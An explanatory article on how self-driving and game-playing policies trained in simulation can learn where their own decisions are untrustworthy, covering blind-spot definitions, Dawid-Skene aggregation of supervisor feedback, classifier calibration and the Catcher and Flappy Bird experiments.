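# How a self-driving car can learn where its own driving policy cannot be trusted

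## What is a blind spot in a driving policy, and why does more training not remove it?

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving car's software that chooses actions, such as holding the lane, braking or pulling over, based on what the car observes. Developers often train the policy in a simulator, a computer model of roads and traffic, where practice is inexpensive and crashes hurt nobody. But no simulator includes everything found on real roads, so a policy trained in one can make systematic errors that cannot be detected from its input. Researchers call the situations where it makes these errors blind spots.

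The usual example is an ambulance. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulator that teaches a car to drive, turn and stop but has no ambulances or fire engines in it. When an ambulance comes up behind the car on a real road, the policy's input represents it as a large white vehicle, much like the others the policy has encountered, so the car keeps driving when it should pull over and stop.

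Ramya Ramakrishnan, then a graduate student at MIT, developed the idea with Julie Shah of MIT and Ece Kamar, Debadeepta Dey and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. Kamar and Horvitz had already worked with Lakkaraju and Caruana on a related problem for classifiers, "unknown unknowns", in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016). Their method sorts data into clusters and focuses its search on those where the classifier errs most. It doesn't carry over easily to driving, where each situation depends on the last, several actions may be acceptable, and a single mistake can be catastrophic.

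Early tests of the method used video games, with a simulated human giving the feedback, according to MIT CSAIL's *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*. The ambulance example also does not describe current robotaxis. Waymo (2024) lists detection of emergency vehicles and sirens among its cars' capabilities, though that is the company's own account.

### The definition

*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest definition of a blind spot. In it, $s$ is a real state of the world, including everything that could matter, such as whether the white vehicle is an ambulance. The policy receives only an observation $o = O(s)$, where $O$ stands for the sensors and software that reduce the state to the terms the policy uses. The policy $\pi$ maps each observation to one action, $\pi(o)$.

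A supervisor, who may be a person or a system with better sensors (the papers say "oracle"), does see $s$. The supervisor judges actions through a function $A(s,a)$, which equals 0 if action $a$ is acceptable in state $s$ and 1 if it is not. An observation is then a blind spot, $B(o)=1$, if

$$\exists\, s \ \text{ such that }\ O(s)=o \ \text{ and }\ A(s,\pi(o))=1.$$

So an observation is a blind spot if the policy's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that produces that observation. The formula doesn't take into account how common that situation is, so one ambulance among ten thousand white vans is enough to make the observation a blind spot.

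This matters when interpreting the output of a blind-spot model, a separate classifier trained to estimate the probability that $B(o)=1$. A value of 0.95 for "large white vehicle behind" means that the observation very probably hides some dangerous case, not that the vehicle now behind the car is 95% likely to be an ambulance.

The definition also depends on the supervisor's standards. In their experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues counted an action as acceptable if its value, meaning the total reward the car can expect afterwards, fell within a margin $\delta$ of the best action's value. With the same policy on the same roads, a stricter supervisor, who allows a smaller margin, would find more blind spots. A blind spot also depends on the policy as well as the observation. A different policy that responded to every large white vehicle with an action acceptable in all cases would have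 no blind spot there, even though it perceived the world just as poorly.

### One observation, two right actions

Perceptual aliasing occurs when different real situations produce the same observation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) illustrates it with an agent that leaves an office and may end up in either of two places. Both look like "hall", but they call for different moves to reach the printer. *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies* (2011) describes early remedies, which were to identify the ambiguous states and avoid them, or to give the agent a short-term memory that might tell the two halls apart. Aliasing does no harm when the situations call for the same driving, so a policy does not need to tell a red lorry from a blue one.

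The ambulance is different because it requires a different action. The car should keep driving at the speed limit when an ordinary white vehicle is behind it, but pull over for an ambulance. The policy receives the same observation in both cases, so it must choose the same action. It will either fail to make way for the ambulance or pull over for every ordinary white vehicle.

More practice in the same simulator changes nothing, because the simulator has no ambulances. Practice on real roads doesn't fix the problem either if the policy's observations still don't distinguish ambulances from white vans. It gives the training process a better estimate of how often each case occurs and how heavily each mistake is penalized. If ambulances are rare, the policy settles more firmly on driving on, unless the penalty for blocking one is large enough to outweigh their rarity. In that case, the policy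 learns to pull over for all the white vans too.

*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves that a policy that always acts validly exists exactly when, for every observation, all the states that could produce it share at least one valid action. If $k$ states look the same and no two share a valid action, the policy's probabilities of success across them add up to at most one, even if it chooses at random. In the worst state, it therefore succeeds at most $1/k$ of the time, or at most half the time for the white van and the ambulance. The paper is a single-author company preprint about teams of AI agents, but the theorem applies to any decision-maker and has a short proof. In Heng's demonstration, a language model solved all 40 tasks when it could see the deciding event. With the event hidden, it solved 12 to 17 of the 40, not significantly better than guessing among three options, whether it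 reasoned for longer, voted or split into roles.

The theorem leaves two ways to remove a blind spot. The car can get new information, and a single bit is enough to separate two lookalike cases, such as whether the vehicle ahead is an ambulance. Or the car can take an action that is acceptable in both cases. Slowing down and leaving room might qualify if the supervisor also accepts it behind an ordinary van, but not if the supervisor accepts only the best action in each case.

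This is why Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2018 to leave the policy alone and learn a separate blind-spot model. This model is a classifier with the same inputs as the policy, so if the policy cannot tell an ambulance from a white car, neither can the classifier. But the classifier only has to mark the observation that both vehicles produce as one where the usual action is sometimes dangerous, so that the car can ask a human for help there. It can also extend that warning to observations that nobody has labelled, on the assumption that blind spots are associated with features the car does register, such as a vehicle's size or colour. The drawback is that many ordinary white vans will trigger false alarms.

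### Features the car cannot sense and features it has learned to ignore

A missing feature is a property of the situation that should change the action but does not affect the policy's choice. In the 2018 and 2020 papers, the car cannot sense it. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) describes a case that is easier to repair, in which the car can sense ambulances. On its simulated highway, the policy receives 27 inputs for the nearest ambulances, alongside similar sets for cars and trucks. But no ambulance appears in training, so the policy learns to ignore the ambulance inputs.

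Because the information is there, the 2019 paper can define blind spots over real states and not over observations. A state belongs to a blind spot if

$$Q^{*}(s,\pi^{*}(s)) - Q^{*}(s,\pi(s)) > \varepsilon,$$

with the notation slightly simplified. Here $\pi^{*}$ is the best possible policy for the real world, $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi^{*}$ from then on, and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. The left-hand side is what the policy's choice costs compared with the best one.

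No amount of training will remove a blind spot caused by a feature that never reaches the policy. If the policy receives a feature but ignores it, more training can help, provided that it includes the missing cases. Ramakrishnan and colleagues still preferred handing control to a human over retraining, partly because learning the correct policy can take much more data than learning where the present one fails. They added that a car without the full set of features may be able to recognise a blind spot but not represent the right policy for it.

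Recent driving systems show both cases. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) presents BevAD, a planner that learned in simulation to make way for an emergency vehicle approaching fast from behind, but only after its developers enlarged the training set. Of two earlier methods that failed, one had too little training data. The other had no all-round cameras, so extra data could not have shown it what was behind it. The evidence for BevAD here is an illustrated scenario, not a success rate. *SteerVLA* (2026) reports driving scores for yielding to emergency vehicles, 70 for an earlier system and 76 for its own, but it tested only five routes, which is too few to conclude much from the difference.

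When the car lacks a sensor it needs, the remedy is to add one. Waymo (2017) described microphones that pick up sirens and software that learns to judge where the sound comes from. The car also needs the direction because it may have to pull over for an ambulance behind it but yield at the junction for one ahead. If it registered only that there was a siren, its observations would still be aliased, because it couldn't tell these two situations apart.

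Software can also discard a distinction that the sensors captured. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a simulation benchmark built around emergency vehicles and how other traffic responds to them, so the gap in the 2018 example is closing. But the simulator has no vehicle sub-categories for the detection labels, and the benchmark exports every vehicle, including ambulances, as "Car". A policy that observed only those labels could not tell an ambulance from an ordinary car, which was the problem in the 2018 example.

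Missing features can also spoil the training examples. Developers often train a policy to imitate an expert program that has full access to the simulator's state. When the expert brakes for a pedestrian whom the learner's cameras cannot see, the learner is taught to brake on what looks like an empty road. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) restricted the expert to what the learner could sense and made it more careful where perception is poor, for instance by driving slower at night and in heavy rain. The learner's average driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a benchmark of long simulated routes, although the expert drove no better. On the shorter routes of Bench2Drive, the learner's score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. I read this as a practical use of the shared-action exit, because the learner still cannot see the hidden pedestrian but now copies behaviour that makes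 sense without seeing one.

### Conflicting feedback, sparse feedback and novelty

Suppose a supervisor sits in the car and intervenes whenever the car's action is unacceptable. Each observation then collects a list of labels, 0 for every action the supervisor allows and 1 for every intervention. The car has driven on many times with a large vehicle beside it, and each time the label was 0. Then one of the vehicles is an ambulance, the car drives on again, and the label is 1. This is conflicting feedback, because the same action for the same observation has been both approved and disapproved. The supervisor has been consistent, but the labels conflict because they refer to different real states that the car represents as the same observation.

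If the supervisor judges the car's action directly and makes no mistakes, a single 1 proves a blind spot, by the definition above, but no number of 0s can rule one out, because the next state that produces the same observation may be one where the action fails. A majority vote would therefore wrongly mark an observation with nine approvals and one intervention as "safe". Ramakrishnan and colleagues instead combine the labels with a statistical procedure that can return "blind spot" even when most of the labels are approvals.

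Feedback is sparse when there are too few labels to judge whether the policy is safe for an observation. Sparse feedback is easier to misread than conflicting feedback because it can look like agreement. Suppose one in a hundred of the vehicles that produce our observation is an ambulance, and encounters are independent. Twenty encounters in a row will then include no ambulance about 82% of the time, leaving only approvals. Even after three hundred encounters, there is still a 5% chance that every label is an approval. Engineers can infer from conflicting labels that some feature is missing, whereas a short run of approvals is mostly a reason to collect more labels.

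Neither of these is the same as novelty, which means that an observation is far from anything in the training data. If the policy's input represents an ambulance only as a large white vehicle, the observation is an ordinary one. A novelty detector needs some feature that distinguishes the new case from the old ones, and an aliased state has no such feature. Ensembles, which train several copies of a policy and treat disagreement among them as a sign of doubt, can fail in the same way, because every copy may choose to keep driving with high confidence.

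Novelty can also cause false alarms. In a 2019 driving test by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the trees are green in the simulator but red outside it. Every scene with a red tree differs from the training data, even though the colour of the trees should not affect how the car drives.

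## How is conflicting or sparse feedback turned into a map of blind spots?

Ramakrishnan and colleagues build the map in four steps. They collect a supervisor's labels for each observation the car encounters, then combine the labels into one estimate per observation. Next, they train a classifier on those estimates to cover unlabelled observations too, and choose a threshold above which the car treats an observation as a blind spot.

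### Collecting the labels

When feedback comes from corrections, the policy drives while the supervisor watches. Ramakrishnan and colleagues record each intervention as 1 and treat no intervention as approval, recorded as 0. When feedback comes from demonstrations, the supervisor drives, and the software works out what the policy would have done at each moment. It records 0 when the two actions match and 1 when they differ.

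Either way, the supervisor has time to give only a limited number of labels, so some observations have many labels, some have one or two, and some have none.

These labels contain two kinds of noise. One is state-representation noise, the papers' term for the effect of lookalikes. Approvals accumulate at a dangerous observation because the ambulance has not yet appeared. This can hide a blind spot but cannot create a false one.

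Action-mismatch noise arises when the label depends on comparing two actions, as it does in demonstrations. Suppose the supervisor changes lanes to pass a slow lorry, and the policy would have stayed behind it. Both actions are acceptable, but the software records a 1. A method that treated every mismatch as dangerous would therefore flag a lot of ordinary driving. This noise increases with the number of actions the supervisor accepts. If only the best action is acceptable, nearly every mismatch is a real fault.

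Real people produce such mismatches too. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned to handle objects. Their corrections often differed from what the fully trained robot would have done in the same states, although the people and the robot both succeeded at roughly 70 to 80% of attempts. *Q-OIL* attributes the differences mainly to tasks that have several good solutions, such as gripping an object from the left or from the right.

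### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

Ramakrishnan and colleagues turn each string of labels into an estimate using an algorithm from work on medical records. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true answer.

The algorithm estimates which observations are probably blind spots and how often blind spots and safe observations each receive a 1. Each estimate depends on the other, so the algorithm starts from a rough guess and alternates between the two calculations until the estimates stop changing appreciably. This approach is known as expectation maximisation, or EM, and Dawid and Skene called it "slow but sure".

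With two classes and two labels, there are only three numbers to learn. The prior $\alpha$ is the share of observations that are blind spots. The other two numbers are $\psi_B$, the chance that a label at a blind spot is a 1, and $\psi_S$, the chance that a label at a safe observation is a 1. Together they fill the confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true class:

| True class | Label 0 (acceptable) | Label 1 (unacceptable) |
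|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1-\psi_S$ | $\psi_S$ |
| Blind spot | $1-\psi_B$ | $\psi_B$ |

Suppose observation $i$ has $n_{i0}$ acceptable labels and $n_{i1}$ unacceptable ones, and let $p_i$ be the current estimate of the probability that the observation is a blind spot. The algorithm starts by setting $p_i$ to the share of the observation's labels that are unacceptable.

The maximisation step takes these estimates as given and recalculates the three numbers, with $N$ as the number of labelled observations:

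$$\alpha=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i,\qquad \psi_B=\frac{\sum_i p_i\,n_{i1}}{\sum_i p_i\,(n_{i0}+n_{i1})},\qquad \psi_S=\frac{\sum_i (1-p_i)\,n_{i1}}{\sum_i (1-p_i)\,(n_{i0}+n_{i1})}.$$

An observation with $p_i=0.6$ adds 0.6 to the count of blind spots and 0.4 to the count of safe observations.

The expectation step then takes the three numbers as given and uses Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability for each observation:

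$$p_i=\frac{\alpha\,\psi_B^{\,n_{i1}}(1-\psi_B)^{n_{i0}}}{\alpha\,\psi_B^{\,n_{i1}}(1-\psi_B)^{n_{i0}}+(1-\alpha)\,\psi_S^{\,n_{i1}}(1-\psi_S)^{n_{i0}}}.$$

For example, four observations might have ten labels each, of which 0, 1, 1 and 6 are mismatches. The starting guesses for the probability that each is a blind spot are then 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6. The first maximisation step gives a prior of 0.2, a mismatch rate of about 0.48 at blind spots and one of about 0.13 at safe observations. The expectation step then moves the last observation from 0.6 to 0.99 and the two with a single mismatch from 0.1 to 0.01. After another round or two, the algorithm settles on one blind spot in four, with mismatch rates near 0.6 at the blind spot and 0.07 at the safe observations. It infers both the blind spot and the noise in the labels from the labels alone.

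Ramakrishnan and colleagues chose the algorithm because it has few parameters to estimate and works well when labels are sparse. One of its two weaknesses is that the answer can depend on the starting guess. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use the same algorithm to combine people's conflicting judgements of chatbot answers. They note that the fit to the labels never gets worse from one round to the next, but that the algorithm may stop at a local optimum, a solution that small changes can't improve even though a better one exists elsewhere.

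The more serious weakness is that the algorithm finds the two groups that best explain the labels, which may not be the blind spots and the safe observations. Ramakrishnan and colleagues saw this in a version of Catcher, a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. In the version representing the real world, some fruit on the right half of the screen was bad and the paddle should have avoided it, but the policy could not tell good fruit from bad.

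When the simulated supervisor always demonstrated the best action, the policy matched it everywhere on the left half. On the right half, the two sometimes differed even where the policy's action was acceptable. The algorithm put observations without any mismatches in one group and all others in the second, so it marked many safe observations as blind spots. With 50,000 labels, it classified only 47.7% of observations correctly. When the supervisor instead picked at random among acceptable actions, mismatches appeared throughout the safe observations. This made the safe observations more alike, and accuracy with the same number of labels rose to 92.9%. With few labels, however, accuracy was lower than when the supervisor always demonstrated the best action.

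### When one intervention settles the matter

Corrections justify a simpler version of the algorithm, because a supervisor who makes no mistakes never interrupts at a safe observation. Ramakrishnan and colleagues build this in by fixing $\psi_S=0$, so that the "safe" row of the confusion matrix reads 1 and 0. The expectation step then reduces to

$$p_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n_{i1}\ge 1,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\alpha(1-\psi_B)^{n_{i0}}}{\alpha(1-\psi_B)^{n_{i0}}+(1-\alpha)} & \text{if } n_{i1}=0.\end{cases}$$

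One intervention is enough to mark an observation as a blind spot. The statistics therefore matter only when an observation has received only approvals, or when the feedback comes from mismatches, where neither label is conclusive.

The table below gives the results for six strings of labels, with invented rates and a prior of 0.1 throughout.

| Labels at one observation | Assumed rates | Probability of a blind spot |
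|---|---|---|
| 10 approvals | 1 encounter in 10 at a blind spot is dangerous | 0.037 |
| 100 approvals | 1 encounter in 1,000 at a blind spot is dangerous | 0.091 |
| 9 approvals, 1 intervention | no interventions at safe observations | 1 |
| 8 matches, 2 mismatches | mismatch rate 0.4 at blind spots, 0.1 at safe observations | 0.065 |
| 7 matches, 3 mismatches | the same | 0.29 |
| 6 matches, 4 mismatches | the same | 0.71 |

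Majority vote would call all six observations safe.

In the top row, a blind spot has a $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, chance of producing ten approvals in a row, while a safe observation always produces them. Ten approvals therefore lower the probability of a blind spot from 0.1 to $0.1\times0.35/(0.1\times0.35+0.9)$, or about 0.037. In the next row, a hundred approvals barely lower it from 0.1, because a blind spot that is dangerous once in a thousand encounters will usually produce a hundred approvals too. To bring the probability below 1%, the car needs 23 approvals if one encounter in ten is dangerous, but about 2,400 if one in a thousand is.

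The algorithm does not distinguish between these cases. It learns a single value of $\psi_B$ for all blind spots, mostly from those where the danger has already appeared. Suppose this value is 0.1, but one of the observations is dangerous only once in a thousand encounters. After a hundred approvals, the algorithm will estimate the probability that this observation is a blind spot at about 0.000003, when it should be 0.091. The estimate can therefore be 30,000 times too low for rare dangers, which a supervisor is least likely to have seen.

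Each mismatch multiplies the odds of a blind spot by 4 (0.4 divided by 0.1), and each match multiplies them by two thirds. The odds start at one to nine, so three mismatches and seven matches bring them to about 0.42 to one, or a probability of 0.29. If the software picks the more likely class, it labels this observation "safe", as majority vote does. But it also records a confidence of only 0.71, so the classifier gives the example less weight. A fourth mismatch would change the label to "blind spot", whereas six mismatches are needed under majority vote.

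Confidence scores are less useful when approvals are sparse. When one encounter in ten is dangerous, an observation approved once enters the training data as "safe" with a confidence of 0.91, and one approved ten times enters with 0.96. The classifier will treat the two almost alike, although the supervisor has hardly examined the first.

### How much the aggregation helps

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared Dawid-Skene with two simpler procedures, majority vote and "all labels", in Catcher. "All labels" skips aggregation and gives the classifier every label as a separate example, so the same observation may appear five times as safe and once as a blind spot. They tested only feedback from mismatches, where they expected Dawid-Skene to help most, and scored each procedure on observations for which it had received labels.

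The researchers evaluated the model by its F1-score, which combines precision (the share of flagged observations that are blind spots) and recall (the share of blind spots that the model flags). They gave more weight to observations the policy encounters often and averaged the results over 25 runs. They tested both a strict supervisor that accepted only the best action and a lenient one that rejected only the worst mistakes.

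With randomly sampled states, Dawid-Skene did much better than both alternatives, whether the supervisor was strict or lenient. Majority vote labeled most observations safe, because matches were much more common than mismatches. "All labels" gave a poor estimate of how common blind spots are. With demonstrations, scores fell overall, because a good driver seldom gets into situations where the policy would fail. Dawid-Skene still did better than both alternatives when the supervisor was strict. When the supervisor was lenient, it did no better than majority vote, though much better than "all labels". Results in a second game, a version of Flappy Bird, followed a similar pattern.

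The tie with majority vote deserves more attention than the wins because ordinary driving resembles demonstrations from a lenient supervisor, in that people usually have several acceptable ways to handle a situation. The clearest advantage came with random sampling, which Ramakrishnan and colleagues call unrealistic because a person would not give feedback on randomly chosen states.

Majority vote is also a weak baseline when danger is rare. For observations with ten labels each, Dawid-Skene in the worked example amounts to a cut-off between three and four mismatches. Unlike a fixed cut-off, it learns the threshold from the data and adjusts it as the number of labels changes. A fixed cut-off of, say, 30% mismatches would have been a harder test than majority vote, but the experiments did not include one.

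### From labelled observations to the rest of the road

Aggregation covers only the observations the supervisor has labelled. To cover the others, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, each grown from a random sample of the data. The forest learns to predict the aggregated label, weighted by confidence, from the observation as the policy represents it.

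This works only if blind spots are associated with something the car can observe. Both games were designed to meet this condition. In Catcher, bad fruit fell only on the right half of the screen, and the policy's input included each fruit's position, so the forest could learn that the right half is risky without distinguishing bad fruit from good. In Flappy Bird, only copper pipes close to the ground were dangerous. The policy's input didn't include what the pipes were made of, but it did include their height.

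The assumption is plausible for ambulances but less so for a plainclothes police officer directing traffic. If nothing in the car's input is associated with the danger, the forest can at best predict the average risk.

Blind spots are usually rare. If they make up 2% of observations, a classifier can be right 98% of the time by labeling everything "safe". To prevent this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues oversample the blind spots, repeating those examples until both classes are equally common in the training data. They try random combinations of settings for the forest and keep the one with the best average F1-score in three-fold cross-validation, where each third of the data serves once as the test set.

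Oversampling makes the scores too high. Suppose 10% of observations are blind spots, and oversampling raises their share of the training data to 50%. Even if the forest's scores are exactly right for the balanced data, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of only 0.1.

To correct for this, Ramakrishnan and colleagues hold back 30% of the data before they oversample and train the final forest. They run the forest on the held-back data and choose the threshold $t$ so that the share of observations above it equals the prior that Dawid-Skene estimated. If the estimated prior is 0.1 and the held-back data contains 300 observations, they set the threshold to flag 30 of them.

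This step, called calibration, adjusts only the threshold. The scores remain inflated, so an engineer cannot read a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance. The method also ignores how bad each kind of error is. An engineer who considers a miss much worse than a needless request for help would choose a lower threshold.

Because the threshold depends on the estimated prior, an error in the prior carries straight through to the car's behaviour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found this when they let the trained policy play Catcher and ask the supervisor for the best action in each flagged state. They compared models trained on demonstrations from the two supervisors described earlier, one who always took the best action and one who picked at random among acceptable actions:

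| Demonstrations (50,000 labels) | Correct after aggregation | Flagged and asked for help | Reward in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the best action | 47.7% | 28.8% of the time | 44.9 |
| Any acceptable action | 92.9% | 15.4% of the time | −9.7 |

The model with the more accurate labels, from Dawid-Skene, earned the lower reward even though it was much better at ranking observations by risk. It scored a random blind spot above a random safe observation with probability 0.96, compared with 0.6 for the other model and 0.5 for guessing. But Dawid-Skene had underestimated the share of blind spots, so the threshold was too high and the policy drove into danger without asking for help. More labels made this worse. The cruder model earned more because it overestimated the danger and asked for help more often.

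When Ramakrishnan and colleagues set the prior to its true value, the model with the more accurate labels performed much better. Nobody would know the true prior on a real road, so they also tried using a third of the labels on optimal demonstrations, which give a cautious estimate of the prior, and the rest on varied ones, which separate the classes better. This mix performed much better than varied demonstrations alone.

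Aggregation needs several labels for the same observation. Observations repeat in these games, but a real car's camera images are almost never identical, so each would have one label at most. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest grouping similar observations first, but they did not test this, and the result would depend on what counts as similar. Groups that are too broad would treat different situations as the same, and groups that are too narrow would have too few labels to combine.

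### What breaks when supervisors err

All the feedback in these experiments came from simulated supervisors. When the feedback took the form of corrections, the supervisor judged every action correctly and immediately, and the constrained algorithm relies on this. Real supervisors make several kinds of mistakes, and these have different effects.

Needless interventions do the most damage to the map. Suppose a nervous supervisor interrupts in 1% of encounters where the policy's action was fine. By its hundredth label, a safe observation has a 63% chance of having received at least one needless intervention, and with $\psi_S$ fixed at zero, one is enough to mark it permanently as a blind spot. More feedback therefore makes the map worse, because the supervisor has more chances to make a mistake. The remedy is to let $\psi_S$ be small but not zero. With $\psi_S=0.01$ and the other numbers as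 in the top row of the earlier table, one intervention in ten labels gives a blind-spot probability of 0.32, instead of 1 with $\psi_S=0$. But a real warning also counts for less, so a single encounter with an ambulance may no longer be enough to identify a blind spot.

Missed interventions are easier to handle. If the supervisor overlooks half of the dangerous cases, the chance of an intervention at a blind spot in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.05. After ten approvals, the probability that the situation is a blind spot is then 0.062 instead of 0.037. The algorithm can learn the lower intervention rate from the data as long as the supervisor overlooks cases at random, but it cannot learn about a danger that the supervisor never notices.

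Late interventions cause both errors. The dangerous observation gets a 0 because the supervisor hasn't reacted yet, and a later, possibly harmless observation gets the 1. Ramakrishnan and colleagues expected this and listed it as future work. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) have since studied it in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, with people supervising a car in simple driving simulations. Some supervisors reacted too slowly, and others waited to see if the car would recover.

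Zhu and colleagues trained driving policies, not blind-spot models, but their experiments also test whether a supervisor's silence should count as approval. One existing method treats the moments just before an intervention as bad and moments with no intervention soon after them as good. On a simulated highway, cars trained this way crashed or left the road in every run. A method that only copies the supervisor's corrections, and so ignores silence, failed in 85% of runs. Zhu and colleagues reduced the failure rate to 34% by asking supervisors to grade how late each intervention was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash they could not prevent. In the other two scenarios, a roundabout and a junction, the differences were much smaller, and the method that counted silence as approval did slightly better than plain copying. The highway result still shows that counting every silence as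 approval can be worse than ignoring silence.

The cars also drove poorly when Zhu and colleagues labelled every moment in the 30-step window before each intervention as bad, which suggests that the window contains both good and bad moments. A blind-spot model would have to work out which moments the supervisor was objecting to.

People may also intervene for reasons that have little to do with the action they interrupt. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated how good each of the robot's actions was relative to the best available one, and found that this ratio was nearly the same in states where people intervened and in states where they did not. Instead, people tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress or was losing progress over a longer stretch.

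If drivers supervising a car behave the same way, they might interrupt it when it waits sensibly behind a stopped bus but not when it drives smoothly in front of an ambulance. The evidence comes from eight people doing slow handling tasks in which nobody could get hurt, so it may not carry over to traffic, where danger is more visible and urgent. Still, it casts doubt on the assumption that an intervention is a judgement on the car's latest action.

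### Different supervisors and repeated encounters

The original algorithm estimates separate error rates for each observer. The blind-spot version uses one confusion matrix for all feedback, which makes sense with a single simulated supervisor but not with a fleet of test cars and dozens of safety drivers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns of the equivalent problem for language models, where developers' estimates can be biased if they assume everyone judges in the same way. If all the safety drivers share one matrix, a few nervous ones could make the roads they usually test on look dangerous.

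Huang and colleagues give each person a separate confusion matrix, and the same change would suit a fleet. Their next step, reducing the weight of any comparison on which reliable people disagree, would not. On their scale of agreement from 0 to 1, a unanimous vote scores 1, and a three-to-two split among equally reliable people scores about 0.03. This weighting is sensible if disagreement is a sign that a question is ambiguous or a matter of taste. In the blind-spot problem, however, conflicting labels from reliable supervisors are the best evidence that the car is missing something, so the method would give too little weight to cases like the ambulance.

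Dawid-Skene also assumes that errors are independent once the true class is known, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states. Driving data can easily violate this assumption. If a white van follows the car for twenty seconds and the software records one label per second, the observation gains twenty approvals, but the supervisor has judged only one vehicle. The formula treats the approvals as twenty separate encounters. With the rates in the top row of the earlier table, it would lower the probability of a blind spot from 0.1 to about 0.013, although one encounter justifies lowering it only to 0.091. Counting each encounter once would avoid the error, if the software can tell where one encounter ends and the next begins.

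Having trustworthy labels for part of the data reduces some of these problems. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) uses Dawid-Skene to combine the answers of two language models that classify code comments. It starts the algorithm from 400 human-verified labels and smooths the confusion matrices with a mild bias towards correct answers, so that no label has to be treated as infallible. Verified labels also tie the two groups to their intended meanings, which would help with the Catcher failure, where the algorithm divided the observations into the wrong groups. For a car, engineers could verify a blind spot from a single recording in which the policy's action was clearly unacceptable, but they could not verify a safe observation this way.

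## Which kind of human feedback finds blind spots best?

Corrections demand more of a supervisor than demonstrations, because the supervisor must watch constantly, but the labels come from situations the policy gets itself into. Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the two in 2018 and extended the tests in 2020. Corrections gave a much better map of the blind spots than demonstrations when the supervisor tolerated small mistakes, but the two maps were about equally good when the supervisor tolerated none. A better map did not always keep the policy out of danger, and in one of the two tests the policy earned more points with the worse map.

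The tests were the video games Catcher and Flappy Bird, and a computer program played the supervisor. No person gave any of the feedback.

### The two games and the simulated supervisor

In Catcher, the policy receives three numbers: the paddle's horizontal position and the fruit's horizontal and vertical positions. During training, it earns more points the closer the paddle is to the fruit. With the bad fruit in the "real" version, it earns more points the further away the paddle stays and loses 100 points if the paddle is directly underneath, which is where the policy moves it.

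In Flappy Bird, the policy steers a bird through gaps between pipes. It earns 10 points for each pipe it passes and a small bonus for flying high before it swoops down to the gap, and it loses 10 points for a crash. In the "real" version, low copper pipes let a heavy wind through, so the bird should approach them close to the ground, and it loses 100 points for flying high there. The policy's input does not show whether a pipe is copper or steel.

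To build the supervisors, Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained another policy on the "real" version with all the information available. They used it to calculate how much each possible mistake would reduce the reward, then ranked the mistakes and chose a cut-off. The strict supervisor accepts only the best action, while the lenient one rejects the worst 5% of possible mistakes in Catcher and the worst 30% in Flappy Bird. Applying one standard everywhere is a simplification. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) points out that a human supervisor might be very strict where safety is at stake and much less strict elsewhere.

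The researchers tested five kinds of feedback. Two are the demonstrations and corrections already described. In the third, the supervisor gives demonstrations, then reviews each mismatch and judges whether the policy's action would have been acceptable. In the last two, the supervisor is given randomly chosen states and either judges the policy's action or only shows the action it would take itself. Random states are unrealistic, but they show how well the method works when the labels cover everything.

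These variants let the researchers change one thing at a time. Reviewing a demonstration changes its labels but keeps the same states. Reviewed demonstrations and corrections both contain direct judgements of the policy's actions, so they differ only in who is driving when the labels are collected.

### Coverage mattered more than accurate labels

The researchers scored each map by its F1-score, which is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

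$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose there are 40 blind spots and the model flags 20 observations, 10 of which are blind spots. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.25 and its F1-score is 0.33. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a model can't get a high score by flagging almost nothing or almost everything.

These are the scores in Catcher for observations that had received no labels:

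| Feedback | Strict supervisor | Lenient supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Random states, policy's action judged | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random states, actions compared | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations with review | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations without review | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |

With the strict supervisor, direct judgements scored almost the same as noisy comparisons, whether the states were random or came from demonstrations. Switching from random states to states from demonstrations cut the score by more than half. The aggregation algorithm could handle noisy labels, but not situations that nobody had labelled.

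The strict supervisor also made the three realistic kinds of feedback nearly interchangeable. It interrupted the policy at every departure from the best action, so a corrected game soon looked much like a demonstration. The lenient supervisor intervened only when a mistake became serious, so corrections included more of the situations that the policy would get into by itself. Corrections then scored 0.520, compared with 0.274 for demonstrations without review and 0.152 for demonstrations with review.

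With the lenient supervisor, even on observations that had labels, demonstrations scored 0.209 without review and 0.084 with it, while corrections scored 0.636. Failure to generalise therefore explains only part of the weakness of demonstrations.

The two columns are harder to compare because the strict supervisor's standard creates more blind spots, and a score of 0.46 is less impressive when blind spots are common. A model that flagged every observation would score 0.46 if 30% of them were blind spots, but only 0.18 if 10% were.

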